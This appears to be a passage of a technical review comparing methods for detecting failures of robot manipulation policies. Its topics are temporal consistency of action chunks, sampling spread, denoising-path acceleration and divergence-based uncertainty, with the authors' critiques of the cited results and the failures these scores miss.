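| Policy | Share of failures | ACE | STAC | ACC | LLMD | ACC or LLMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
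| X-VLA | 0.36 | 0.82 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.31 | 0.96 / 0.27 | 0.87 / 0.20 | 0.94 / 0.18 |
| π0.5 | 0.17 | 0.73 / 0.43 | 0.45 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.46 | 0.64 / 0.52 | 0.72 / 0.47 |

STAC is close to perfect on X-VLA but the weakest score on π0.5, while ACC is near the top on both. Every score drops on π0.5 partly because failures are rarer there, which lowers AUCPR even for an equally good score. Episode length might partly explain STAC's 1.00 on X-VLA, since the paper describes running episodes to the time limit only for the real robot, but length should have helped STAC on π0.5 as well.

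The results at fixed thresholds appear to contain a misprint. On the ten long tasks with X-VLA, the combination catches 74% of failures and LLMD alone catches 100%, which is impossible if either alarm is enough to flag a failure. The columns for LLMD and STAC were probably swapped.

### ActProbe: the same signal with labelled failures

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, start from an even simpler comparison, temporal consistency error (TCE):

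TCE = mean of (a_{i,d} − b_{i,d})²

The mean covers all overlapping steps i and all components d of the action, not just the hand's position, so TCE can include disagreement about the gripper, which ACC ignores. For OpenVLA, whose predictions don't overlap, Huang and colleagues compare each action with the next one, much as Park and colleagues did.

ActProbe feeds TCE into a small neural network with about 24,000 parameters instead of comparing it with a threshold directly. At every prediction, the network also receives the chunk's magnitude (the square root of the sum of its squared components) and the elapsed share of the time limit. It keeps a memory of earlier values, initialised from an encoding of the task instruction, and outputs a probability of failure. Huang and colleagues trained it on successful and failed episodes, labelling every step with the episode's final outcome. The monitor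 raises an alarm when the highest probability so far passes a threshold calibrated on successful episodes.

To test early detection, they computed the AUROC from the highest score in the first quarter of each episode. GR00T is another VLA, and RoboCasa is a simulator of household tasks.

| Policy and tasks | STAC-Single | SAFE-MLP | ActProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 on LIBERO-10, seen | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
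| π0 on LIBERO-10, unseen | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| GR00T on RoboCasa, seen | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| GR00T on RoboCasa, unseen | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| π0.5 on RoboCasa, seen | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| π0.5 on RoboCasa, unseen | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| π0.5 on long RoboCasa tasks, seen | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

ActProbe beats STAC-Single in every comparison, by 2 to 15 points. STAC-Single, which is not trained on failures, beats the trained SAFE-MLP on two of the three unseen sets, although SAFE-MLP was clearly ahead overall in Gu and colleagues' tests. SAFE-MLP depends on internal features that partly reflect what the training scenes looked like, and Huang and colleagues argue that this limits its transfer to new tasks.

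Elapsed time may inflate some of these figures. If the first quarter means a quarter of each episode's length, and episodes end on success, failures have a longer first quarter. At typical LIBERO-Spatial episode lengths, it would contain about three predictions for a success and seven for a failure, giving failures more chances of a high score. ActProbe's network also takes the time as an input. Huang and colleagues report no baseline that uses time alone.

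It is also unclear how much of the improvement over STAC-Single comes from disagreement, because Huang and colleagues did not report a comparison with and without chunk magnitude. They did test adding the hand's position and velocity as features. Results on seen tasks barely changed, but on unseen tasks the AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.63 for OpenVLA and from 0.73 to 0.69 for GR00T. The added features apparently made the network fit the training tasks more closely.

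A small real-world test used 12 recorded trials of a humanoid robot on each of two unseen picking tasks. ActProbe judged 6 trials of the first task and 5 of the second correctly, compared with 0 and 1 for STAC-Single and 2 and 3 for SAFE-MLP. ActProbe did best, but on any 12 trials, the better of always raising an alarm and never raising one is correct at least 6 times. All the thresholds came from simulations of a different robot, so the test mainly shows how poorly they transferred.

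### Why chance conflicts did not ruin the single-sample scores

Agia and colleagues found that a distance between individual chunks performed poorly on Push-T. The steering example shows why this result is plausible. The values below are calculated for that example and are not published results. The squared error compares the chunk the robot executed with one new sample, while the MMD compares large batches of samples.

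| Old samples | New samples | Average squared error | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| all at +1 | all at +1 | 0 | 0 |
| half at −1, half at +1 | half at −1, half at +1 | 2 | 0 |
| spread evenly from −1 to +1 | spread evenly from −1 to +1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| half at −1, half at +1 | all on the side the robot took | 0 | 0.49 |
| all at −1 | all at +1 | 4 | 1.96 |

When the policy is equally likely to choose either side, the two samples agree half the time, with an error of 0, and conflict half the time, with an error of 4. The average error is therefore 2, even though the distribution has not changed. The even spread is more dangerous but scores only a third as high.

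The single-sample score does better in the fourth row. The new chunk continues the old one, so the error is zero, while STAC still counts plans the robot never executed. *VLA-FAIL* gives this as the reason ACC often beats STAC. However, the distance that failed for Agia and colleagues was also measured from the executed chunk. The Cups results don't support the explanation either. Cups was the task designed to offer many choices, so ACC's advantage should have been greatest there, but the two scores were level in AUCPR on both policies.

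Smoothing probably helps by making the score vary less, though the conflicts remain. Ignoring the division by movement, ACC's raw score in the second row is 0 or 2, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. After smoothing, the average is still 1, but the standard deviation falls to 0.23 if the draws are independent. Chance conflicts then add a nearly constant amount to the score, which calibration can account for. Agia and colleagues' running total also averages out chance conflicts, so smoothing can't explain the whole difference.

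The fine-tuned policies may produce less varied samples. To make ACE work on X-VLA, VLA-FAIL needed cells 50 times narrower than on π0.5 in the real tasks and 1,000 times narrower in simulation. This suggests that X-VLA's samples lie very close together, in which case one sample represents the distribution almost as well as 32. This evidence is indirect because VLA-FAIL chose the cell sizes for performance and did not report the spread of the samples.

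The choice of test episodes probably matters as well. On Close Box, the distance to the closest new sample flagged most of the successes with unfamiliar boxes as failures. In the VLA-FAIL experiments, the policies failed in most unfamiliar layouts, so such successes are scarce and a score that rises whenever the scene is unfamiliar will look accurate. Separate results for successes in familiar and unfamiliar layouts would show whether ACC has the same weakness.

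Huang and colleagues compared distances more directly, using π0.5 on RoboCasa. With the full ActProbe network, squared error reached an AUROC of 0.72 on unseen tasks and MMD reached 0.66. For one old and one new chunk and a fixed bandwidth, MMD is an increasing function of squared error that levels off at 2. If Huang and colleagues computed MMD that way, their result would show that the size of large disagreements is informative. It would not test whether comparing whole distributions helps, so it would not overturn the earlier finding.

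They also compared disagreement on the overlap with disagreement between repeated samples, using squared error and the same simple network for both. The overlap reached 0.64 on seen tasks and 0.71 on unseen ones, against 0.63 and 0.68 for repeated samples. Their reproduction of FIPER reached 0.71 on the unseen tasks, one point below ActProbe. These gaps are too small to show that the overlap carries more information, but it needs no extra samples, so it is worth using even if it only performs equally well.

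### Counting changes of direction

A monitor can also look for indecision in the actions the robot has already executed, without comparing predictions. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026), a single-author preprint, measures how often a robot reverses direction. It defines the reversal rate as the share of time steps and joints at which the action changes sign. Push-T actions are positions between 0 and 512, which never change sign, so the measure presumably counts changes in the direction of movement.

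The reversal rate predicted failure on Push-T with an AUROC of 0.79 for Diffusion Policy and 0.93 for VQ-BeT, which chooses from a learned list of discrete actions. It reached 0.91 for ACT on a simulated two-armed task. ACT has no sampling randomness, so its oscillation can't come from switching between random samples.

These figures come from 50 to 100 episodes per policy and two simulated tasks, which is a narrow basis for calling the measure universal, as Gupta does. He also computed the measure over whole episodes. A robot that has already failed may move back and forth until time runs out, so a high AUROC doesn't mean reversals give an early warning.

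ActProbe's second input is chunk magnitude, which Huang and colleagues include because they expect oversized corrections before a failure. Gupta tested a related signal, how often a policy exceeded a speed limit, and found that it detected failures with AUROCs of 0.69 for VQ-BeT, 0.52 for ACT and 0.41 for Diffusion Policy. With Diffusion Policy, successful episodes tended to contain slightly more violations, which he attributes to larger, more confident movements. ActProbe's network can learn from its labels whether large movements predict success or failure, but a fixed rule that treats them as a warning would be wrong for some policies.

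### Controllers that enforce agreement

ACC and TCE assume that the policy's new plan can differ freely from its previous one. Some controllers limit this difference to make the robot move more smoothly. Real-time chunking (2025) computes the next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one. It fixes the steps that will have passed by the time the new chunk is ready and steers the rest of the overlap towards the old plan. ACC and TCE are therefore zero on the fixed steps, whatever the policy would otherwise have predicted, and the steering lowers them on the rest of the overlap.

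Suppose the old chunk in the steering example goes right and the policy would now go left every time. The squared error is 4 without the constraint, but with it the new chunk may continue to the right and score close to 0, even though the observation no longer supports that plan. A monitor could recover the signal by generating one extra chunk without the constraint, but these scores were meant to avoid that additional sample. Temporal ensembling, the averaging that Zhao and colleagues used, is less of a problem because the separate predictions are still available before the program averages them.

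Bidirectional decoding (2024) samples many chunks and chooses among them by closeness to the previous plan and a second criterion. If it used closeness alone, the remaining disagreement would be the distance from the old plan to the nearest new sample, which is essentially the distance that performed poorly for Agia and colleagues. This distance would be near zero while the policy still samples both sides, and it would still be 4 after a complete reversal, because no sample would continue the old plan. Since the controller already draws a batch of samples, a monitor could also compute STAC from them with little extra computation.

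Neither *VLA-FAIL* nor Huang and colleagues report a test under either controller, so their accuracy figures apply to ordinary receding-horizon control. A threshold calibrated under that control would probably be too high for a robot whose controller suppresses disagreement.

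## Estimating uncertainty from the denoising process itself

ACC and TCE compare overlapping chunks, so they cannot be computed when a robot executes a whole chunk before predicting the next one. But the process of generating a single chunk also provides some evidence about sampling spread. A flow-matching policy generates a chunk by moving an array of noise through a series of intermediate points, and the shape of that path depends on how widely the possible actions are spread.

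### The velocity points at the expected action

During training, each noisy chunk x lies on the line between a noise array x₀ and a demonstrated chunk a:

x = (1 − s) · x₀ + s · a

The target for the velocity there is a − x₀. Many pairs of noise and chunk can produce the same x, however, and the training loss is lowest when the network outputs the average of their directions. Rearranging the formula gives a − x₀ = (a − x)/(1 − s), so that average is

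v(x, s) = (m(x, s) − x) / (1 − s)

Here m is the expected final action, the average of all the chunks that could have produced x, weighted by their probability for the current observation. The velocity points from the noisy chunk x to m. Dividing the distance between them by the remaining time, 1 − s, gives the speed needed to reach m at s = 1.

Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build on this formula in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*. If only one action is possible, m is that action at every point, so every path runs straight to it at constant velocity. If several actions are possible, m shifts as the noisy chunk moves closer to some of them than to others. Differentiating the formula along the path shows that the velocity's rate of change equals the rate of change of m divided by 1 − s, so the velocity is constant exactly when the expected action m does not change.

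In the steering example with half the samples at −1 and half at +1, m is tanh(s · x/(1 − s)²). At s = 0, m is zero wherever the path starts, so every path first heads towards the obstacle in the middle, then turns to one side as m moves towards −1 or +1.

### Denoising acceleration

Rao and colleagues turn this into a score called denoising acceleration, or accel. At every prediction, the monitor goes through these steps:

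1. It records the velocities v₀ … v₍ₙ₋₁₎ that the policy computes anyway during its n denoising steps.
2. It adds up the lengths of the changes from each velocity to the next.
3. It divides the sum by the average length of the velocities.

accel = (‖v₁ − v₀‖ + … + ‖v₍ₙ₋₁₎ − v₍ₙ₋₂₎‖) / mean ‖vₜ‖

Scoring the denoising path requires no extra samples, training or evaluations of the network. The monitor can also score only the first few denoising steps.

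Rao and colleagues prove that accel is zero if only one action is possible, and that when the spread of actions is small, its average grows in proportion to their variance. The proof assumes a perfectly trained network and a distribution that changes only in width. It also averages over the starting noise, while the monitor uses a single path.

A calculation with one action value, which is not from their paper, shows where the small-spread result stops working. Suppose the possible actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The path from x₀ is then x₀ · r(s), with

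r(s) = √((1 − s)² + s²σ²)

The velocity changes at the rate x₀ · r″(s), where r″ = σ²/r³. The table gives the accumulated change as a multiple of |x₀|.

| Part of the path | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to s = 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.33 | 22 |
| ten denoising steps | 0.38 | 1.24 | 3.3 |
| up to s = 1 | 1 + σ = 1.1 | 1 + σ = 1.5 | 1.4 |

The larger spread has 25 times the variance of the smaller one. Halfway along the path, it also changes the velocity by nearly 25 times as much, but by the endpoint the two changes are almost equal. This is because near s = 1 the remaining noise becomes smaller than σ, and m moves from the average action to the particular action that the policy is generating. The same happens for any nonzero spread, however small, so the small-spread approximation holds for a partial path but not up to the endpoint. Rao and colleagues make the same restriction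 in their proof but don't mention it in the proposition.

A policy with ten denoising steps last computes its velocity at s = 0.9, so it avoids the worst of this. The full path still ranks the two spreads correctly, but with less contrast between them, so errors in a trained network can more easily reverse the ranking.

### How well accel tracks the spread

To test accel, Rao and colleagues repeatedly sampled chunks for the same observation, measured their spread, and calculated the rank correlation between spread and accel. A correlation of 1 means that both measures rank the predictions identically. They used four VLAs and three simulated benchmarks, including D3IL, where a robot must get around six obstacles. Each cell gives the correlation for the full path, then for the best partial path.

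| Policy | D3IL | LIBERO | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.54 / 0.79 | 0.38 / 0.68 |
| SmolVLA | 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.64 / 0.82 |
| GR00T | 0.62 / 0.64 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.57 / 0.59 |
| VLA-JEPA | – | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.55 / 0.59 |

These correlations are substantial for a score that requires no extra computation, though the full path correlates only weakly with spread on RoboCasa with π0.5. The correlations pool all predictions on a benchmark, so differences between tasks may account for part of them.

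Partial paths usually did better, as expected from the calculation. Rao and colleagues also attribute this to the division by 1 − s, which makes the last velocity changes large and sensitive to small errors. They claim in their appendix that the best correlation never comes at the last step, but their results contain two exceptions, GR00T and VLA-JEPA on LIBERO. Both models take only four denoising steps, so their last velocity is at s = 0.75, further from the endpoint. The small number of steps can't fully explain the exceptions, because the best correlation for π0.5 on LIBERO still came about 40% of the way along when the researchers varied its number of steps from 4 to 20. The advantage of partial paths is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best length on the same data.

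A larger gap in the theory is that it describes a network that has learned the true distribution of actions for an observation. The training data contain no such distribution for an unfamiliar situation, so the network extrapolates, and the proof doesn't guarantee that its paths will bend. Rao and colleagues show that they can bend, using a small network trained on six artificial observations. The generated actions had a spread of 0.08 for a familiar observation with one good action, 0.75 for a familiar observation with two good actions, and 0.44 for an unfamiliar observation. The researchers chose these three as clear examples, so the values aren't typical, but they show that an ordinary choice between two good actions can produce more spread than an unfamiliar situation.

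### From the slope of the velocity to a covariance

Bending is an indirect sign of spread. If the network is perfectly trained, the velocity field also determines the covariance of the final action exactly. The Jacobian of the velocity, J, is the matrix that describes how each component of v changes with each component of x. Since m = x + (1 − s) · v, multiplying a small change in x by the matrix I + (1 − s) · J gives the resulting change in m.

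The same change in m can also be calculated from the noise. Moving x slightly makes the actions in that direction more probable, which shifts their average in proportion to how widely they are spread. For Gaussian noise, the matrix is s/(1 − s)² times the covariance. Setting the two expressions equal gives

Cov(a given x) = ((1 − s)²/s) · [I + (1 − s) · J]

If only one action is possible, J is −I/(1 − s) and the covariance is zero, as it should be.

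Lv, Xing and colleagues (2026) derived this identity in *Uncertainty in a Single Pass*, which others cite as *Divergence Is Uncertainty*. The total variance depends only on the trace of J, which is the divergence of the velocity field. The program estimates the trace by averaging ε · Jε over many vectors ε of random +1s and −1s. Each vector needs an extra differentiation pass through the network, and Lv and colleagues used 64 vectors. Their variance estimate can be negative because the Jacobian of a trained network need not match any real distribution, and they set negative estimates to zero.

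The experiments used small photographs and brain scans, not robots. On the photographs, the rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual reconstruction error rose from 0.68 at s = 0.3 to 0.97 at s = 0.9. The implementation took about nine seconds per image to estimate uncertainty, which is far too long for robot control. One reason for developing accel was to avoid this delay.

The monitor measures a different spread depending on where on the path it applies the identity. The values below are calculated for the steering example.

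| Samples | Variance near s = 0 | Variance at s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| all at +1 | 0 | 0 |
| half at −1, half at +1 | 1 | about 0 |
| spread evenly from −1 to +1 | 0.33 | about 0.012 |

Near the start of denoising, any action is still possible, so the variance is that of all the samples. At s = 0.9, it covers only the actions still compatible with an almost finished chunk. A path heading for +1 can no longer end at −1, so a choice between two distinct good actions adds nothing to the variance, while actions spread evenly over a range still add to it.

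A late measurement levels off as σ grows, so it barely distinguishes moderate scatter from extreme scatter. For a normal distribution, the variance at s = 0.9 is 0.0055 if σ is 0.1, 0.0118 if σ is 0.5 and 0.0122 if σ is 1. Measuring early is also hard, because the factor in front of the bracket magnifies any error in the Jacobian. That factor is 98 at s = 0.01, the value that Lv and colleagues use for networks that generate an image in one step.

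### Choosing how many steps to execute

*Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues, 2026) applied the identity to π0.5 to decide how many actions the robot should execute before the next prediction, not to raise alarms. Its method, DUAC, computes the part of the covariance that belongs to each future action in the chunk, at s = 0.9 and with 40 random vectors. It then averages the uncertainty over the first action, the first two, the first three and so on, and stops execution just before the largest jump in the average. If five actions have uncertainties of 1, 1, 1, 4 and 4, the averages are 1, 1, 1, 1.75 and 2.2, so the robot executes three. A lower limit on the number of actions executed prevents it from replanning too often.

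An older method, Adaptive Action Chunking (AAC), applies the same rule to the entropy of 20 sampled chunks. On LIBERO-Pro, which moves the objects in the LIBERO tasks, the policy alone took 68 milliseconds to generate a chunk. Estimating uncertainty as well raised the total to 204 milliseconds with DUAC and 583 with AAC. The robot succeeded in 49.2% of episodes with DUAC, 48.7% with AAC and 47.2% with k fixed at 10. On RoboCasa, it succeeded in 52.3% with DUAC, 47.1% with AAC and 51.8% with k fixed at 25. DUAC is clearly faster than AAC, but it succeeds only slightly more often than a well-chosen fixed k.

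One LIBERO task shows the effect of measuring uncertainty late in denoising. The robot has to put two moka pots on a stove and can start with either, so AAC's entropy is much higher than on other tasks, while DUAC's score is only slightly higher. Both methods succeeded in 75% of episodes, but DUAC made 14.7% fewer predictions.

An adaptive k would complicate the use of some of the other monitors. When Agia and colleagues reduced k from 8 to 2 on Push-T, STAC missed far more failures. A rule that shortens k whenever the policy is uncertain could therefore make STAC less sensitive at those times.

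### Adding noise to the policy's own actions

The same spread appears in the training loss. When several actions could have produced x, even a perfect network can't predict a − x₀ exactly. Its unavoidable squared error is the total variance of the action a, conditional on x, divided by (1 − s)². *Training-Free Refinement of Flow Matching with Divergence-based Sampling* (2026) proves a general version of this link between the loss and the divergence, and uses it to steer samples away from ambiguous points.

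A monitor can measure this loss while the robot works by generating a chunk, adding fresh noise to it, and checking how accurately the network predicts that noise. The same check on a diffusion policy gives the denoising loss that almost matched STAC on Close Box. Agia and colleagues averaged it over 256 sampled chunks and ten noise levels, so their version saved no sampling. When they added a comparison over time, by testing the new prediction against the previous observation, accuracy fell from 94% to 86% because the score flagged 63% of the successful runs with unfamiliar boxes.

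The formula may also explain why the loss performed worse on Push-T. Under heavy noise, the network can't identify a chunk's route, so the loss rises even when the policy chooses cleanly between two good routes. Averaging over all noise levels mixes this harmless error with the scatter that remains at low noise. Agia and colleagues did not report the noise levels separately, so this explanation is untested.

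*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) uses the loss to decide when a robot in training is uncertain enough to ask an expert for help. The expert then takes over, and the expert's actions are added to the training data. Diff-DAgger generates one chunk, averages its loss over 512 combinations of noise and noise level, and compares the average with the losses on the training data. In most tasks, the robot asks for help if the average exceeds the 99th percentile of the training losses for two predictions in a row.

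Lee and colleagues compared this with Ensemble-DAgger, which measures disagreement among five separately trained policies. Across four simulated task settings, Diff-DAgger had an average TPR of 0.85 and a TNR of 0.76, while the ensemble had 0.58 and 0.40, no better than chance. On a pushing task with demonstrations from one expert, Diff-DAgger had a TPR of 0.83 and a TNR of 0.92. With two experts who rotated the object in opposite directions, the TPR rose to 1.00 but the TNR fell to 0.52. The lower TNR may mean that the loss is more sensitive to multimodality than Lee and colleagues argue, but they also lowered the threshold to the 90th percentile for the second test, which would increase false alarms by itself.

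### Detecting failures with a single path

Rao and colleagues compared most of these scores as failure detectors, using their four VLAs on LIBERO and RoboCasa. They calculated accel only for the actions that the robot executed, and left out the last denoising step. To turn a score z into an alarm, they used a running total that can fall again:

S ← max(0, S + z − μ − 0.25 · σ_z)

μ and σ_z are the mean and standard deviation of the score in 50 successful episodes. The total S grows only while the score is clearly above normal. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a conformal threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate, and the measured rates were close to that. The sampling scores used 32 chunks per prediction. Straightness, another score that needs no extra sampling, is the distance from the start of the path to its end, divided by the path's length. The table gives the TPR over the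 eight combinations of policy and benchmark.

| Score | Average TPR | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (trained on successes and failures) | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| accel | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Straightness | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| STAC | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| FIPER | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Diff-DAgger's loss | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| logpZO | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
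| RND | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

Accel almost matches SAFE without using labelled failures, although SAFE had only 16 successes and 16 failures to learn from. Accel's lead over STAC comes from a single setting, RoboCasa, where π0.5 executed its whole chunk before predicting again. STAC therefore had no overlap between chunks to compare, and its TPR was 0.06. Over the other seven settings, both methods average 0.68, but accel does not need STAC's 32 samples. It also works where chunks do not overlap.

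On RoboCasa with SmolVLA, accel caught 77% of failures and ACE only 25%. If accel merely estimated spread, it should not beat ACE, which measures spread directly, by so much. Perhaps ACE loses too much information by dividing hand positions into cells, or perhaps accel also responds to irregularities in the network that barely affect the final actions. Rao and colleagues could have tested these explanations by using the resampled spread from their correlation study to detect failures, but they report no such test.

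Episode length may inflate these results too. With π0.5 on LIBERO, successes took 15.5 predictions on average, while failures ran to a limit of 28, 30 or 52. More than half of the failures outlasted the longest calibration success. Rao and colleagues reasonably conclude that there is no real data to set a threshold for each time step that late in an episode. But their running total, S, still depends on length. If one task's scores are always half a standard deviation above the average for all tasks, S grows by about 0.25 σ_z per prediction even when nothing is wrong. It reaches 3.9 σ_z after 15.5 predictions and 13 σ_z after 52, so a threshold between those values would flag the long episodes only because of their length.

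The reported lead times also need care because they are measured to the time limit, and the decisive mistake may already have happened when the alarm sounds. Accel's median alarm came 18 to 34 predictions before the limit, depending on the setting. In one example, a pitcher slipped out of the robot's gripper at about the 21st prediction, and the alarm came several predictions later. Many of the false alarms came in episodes where the robot stalled or lost an object and then recovered.

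The failures that accel missed were mostly of two kinds. Some occurred in tasks that required great precision, such as pressing a small microwave button, where the errors that caused failure were too small to stand out from ordinary variation in the score. In others, the policy misunderstood the task. One robot turned on the wrong burner instead of turning off the right one, and accel stayed low throughout. Rao and colleagues expect that resampling would not have corrected this action, because the mistake arose before denoising began. If so, a more accurate estimate of sampling spread would have been just as low.

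## Confident but wrong actions: the failures these scores miss

The score stayed low while the robot turned on the wrong burner, and every score described so far can miss a failure in the same way. A monitor computes these scores from the policy's predictions, or from the steps by which the network generates them, without comparing the predictions with what the task requires. If the predictions are concentrated and stay the same over time, the scores are low even when the actions are wrong.

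In the steering example, all the samples can be at +1 whether the right side is free or blocked. Lowering the threshold would not help, because any threshold low enough to flag the blocked scene would also flag the free one. Drawing more samples would only confirm that the policy goes right.

A formula adapted from *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* makes the argument more general. It splits a sampled action into three parts:

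A = c + b + ε

Here c is a correct action, b is the policy's systematic error for the current input, and ε is random variation that averages to zero. Samples for one observation share c and b, so sampling spread depends only on ε. For temporal consistency, a shift in the average prediction comes from a change in b if the correct action on the overlap has not changed. A monitor can therefore detect a systematic error that changes over time, but a constant error cancels out. With the right side blocked, c is −1, b is 2 and ε is zero at every prediction.

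This shows that a policy can agree with itself and still fail, but not how often that happens. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) offers a comparison from language-model agents that carry out tasks in several steps. On one of its measures, pairs of successful runs had an agreement of 0.95 and pairs of failed runs 0.40, so agreement was usually a good sign. But for one small model on airline tasks, agreement predicted success worse than chance. That model never solved 31 of the 50 tasks, and its runs often agreed because they repeated the same unsuccessful behaviour. How well agreement predicts success therefore depends on how a particular system tends to fail.

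### Scenes that mostly produce calm failures

Agia and colleagues tested Sentinel on changes to the scene that mainly cause task progression failures, their term for confident failures. In the Cover Object task, two mobile arms have 13 seconds to cover at least three quarters of a box with a cloth. The policy learned from 50 scripted demonstrations. When the researchers placed the box outside the range of positions in those demonstrations, the success rate fell from 98% to 3%. In the failed attempts, the arms typically released the cloth before reaching the box.

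The other task was Close Box, again with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The policy closed none of them, though it had closed 41% in the experiment on erratic failures. The paper does not explain how the two sets of boxes differed.

The vision-language model received the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It was prompted to write questions about how the robot and objects were moving, answer them, then decide whether the robot was failing. The program queried it twice per episode. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR), then the true negative rate (TNR), for familiar and unfamiliar scenes combined.

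| Monitor | Cover Object | Close Box |
|---|---|---|
| STAC with MMD | 0.12 / 0.93 | 0.65 / 0.97 |
| Distance to the closest new sample | 0.09 / 0.93 | 0.71 / 0.97 |
| Variance of the samples | 0.00 / 0.77 | 0.25 / 1.00 |
| Vision-language model | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| Sentinel (STAC or vision-language model) | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.86 |

Over both tasks, STAC caught 44% of the failures and Sentinel caught 93%, with a false-alarm rate about 7 percentage points higher than STAC's. The published rates imply that STAC caught 4 of 34 failures in Cover Object and 34 of 52 in Close Box. The 44% therefore averages two very different results, and it would have been lower with more Cover Object episodes.

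The variance results are the most direct evidence that the policy was confident in Cover Object. Variance flagged none of the failures but 23% of the successes, so high variance was, if anything, a sign of success.

STAC's TPR in Cover Object may also be low because STAC ignores the gripper commands, and the typical mistake was to release the cloth too early. Rerunning it with those commands included would show how many of the misses are due to leaving them out.

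Most of the improvement came from the vision-language model. Going by the published rates, it would have caught 87% of the failures by itself, with a false-alarm rate of 9%. Adding STAC caught five more of the 86 failures but raised three more false alarms. STAC was also faster. On the unfamiliar boxes, its alarms came after 9 seconds on average, while the vision-language model's came after 22 seconds, close to the 24-second limit. In Cover Object, the vision-language model's alarms came after 12 of the 13 seconds.

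By that time, an unfinished task is very likely to fail, so these alarms give little warning. Agia and colleagues argue that task progression failures do not need urgent intervention. This is reasonable when a robot leaves a cloth in the wrong place, but not when it puts a hot pan on a plastic chair.

The 93% may also be optimistic because it uses whichever vision-language model performed best on each task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged Cover Object, by majority vote over three prompts, and GPT-4o judged Close Box. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o flagged 95% of the successes in Cover Object as failures, and Claude flagged 69% of those in Close Box. This experiment does not show that a single model can cover every task, though newer models may be more consistent.

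### What causes a calm failure

Cover Object is the best-documented case of a policy extrapolating smoothly in an unfamiliar scene. The policy had learned a smooth sequence of carrying and releasing, and it produced a similar one when the box was somewhere else.

A second, less clear case comes from *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026). Covering part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle reduced its successes from 57 to 17 out of 100 episodes. Mahato and Ren measured disagreement by shifting each image slightly several times and calculating the variance of the resulting actions. Within failed episodes, this variance did not distinguish the last 15 steps before the failure from other steps (AUROC 0.496). A linear classifier using the network's internal activations reached 0.972.

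This result suggests that the actions did not become less stable as the failure approached. Disagreement may still have been high throughout the failed episodes, because a score that stays high also has an AUROC near 0.5 in this test. The classifier's result is also optimistic, since its training and test episodes shared tasks and starting positions. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the same classifier reached only 0.689.

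**Stalling.** If a policy predicts no movement at every step, its predictions are perfectly consistent. Stalls can be common. In *Failing Forward* (2026), the robot attempted no action in 96 of 424 failed episodes. No published work appears to test STAC, ACE or a similar score on episodes labelled as stalls.

*Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) provides the closest measurement. It studies world action models, which predict both the robot's actions and how the scene will change, and scores how consistent the two predictions are. Successful episodes usually scored higher, but on some tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed episodes scored higher. In those failures, the predicted scene was often almost static and the robot made little visible progress, so the predictions were trivially accurate. This score differs from temporal consistency between action chunks, but a robot that does nothing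 can score well on both.

**Going to the wrong object or place.** Researchers measured a score in the wrong-burner case, but that was a single episode. *ProbeAct* (2026) shows how large such errors can be. It tested OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that predicts action chunks, in 300 simulated episodes with rearranged objects. When the robot first closed its gripper, its hand was on average 7.8 cm from the target in successful episodes and 34.9 cm away in failed ones. In the same failed episodes, a small model that read the network's hidden features located the target with an error of only 10 to 12 cm (the paper gives two figures). The network therefore had useful information about the target's location that its actions did not reflect.

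*ProbeAct* does not report a disagreement score, and sampling spread would have been useless here because OpenVLA-OFT has no sampling randomness. It outputs the same action chunk every time for the same observation, whether or not the chunk is correct.

**Misread instructions.** *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes failures in which the robot makes valid motions but selects the wrong object, relation or order. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* gives an idea of how many of these errors repeated sampling can reveal. On LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA succeeded in 85.6% of episodes with its exact training instruction and 47.6% with a reworded one. Sampling four actions for the reworded instruction at each step and executing the one closest to the others raised success to 58.0%.

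Reducing the random variation thus recovered about 10 of the 38 percentage points. Most of the rest is probably systematic error shared by all four samples, although four samples do not remove all random variation. The policy's confidence also helped little. Among the training instruction and three rewordings, the training instruction produced the most probable actions only 37% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

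These figures are success rates, not detection rates, and OpenVLA is not a diffusion or flow-matching policy. One of the researchers also judged that 32% of the rewordings changed the task, though the success rate fell by a similar amount when they counted only the rewordings that didn't.

**Carrying on after a missed grasp.** In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the robot missed its grasp but continued with the placing motion. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) includes this behaviour among its failure types. Grasping problems were the root cause of 63% of the failures in *Failing Forward*, but that figure does not separate robots that carried on from robots that tried again. No one seems to have published results for a disagreement score on robots that carry on after a missed grasp.

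*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains that confidence can remain high because a policy assigns a probability to its next action, not to the success of the whole task. The next action may be obvious even when the task has become impossible. In one of the paper's own examples, however, the policy's confidence fell sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through an episode and stayed low, and the robot eventually knocked over a wine bottle.

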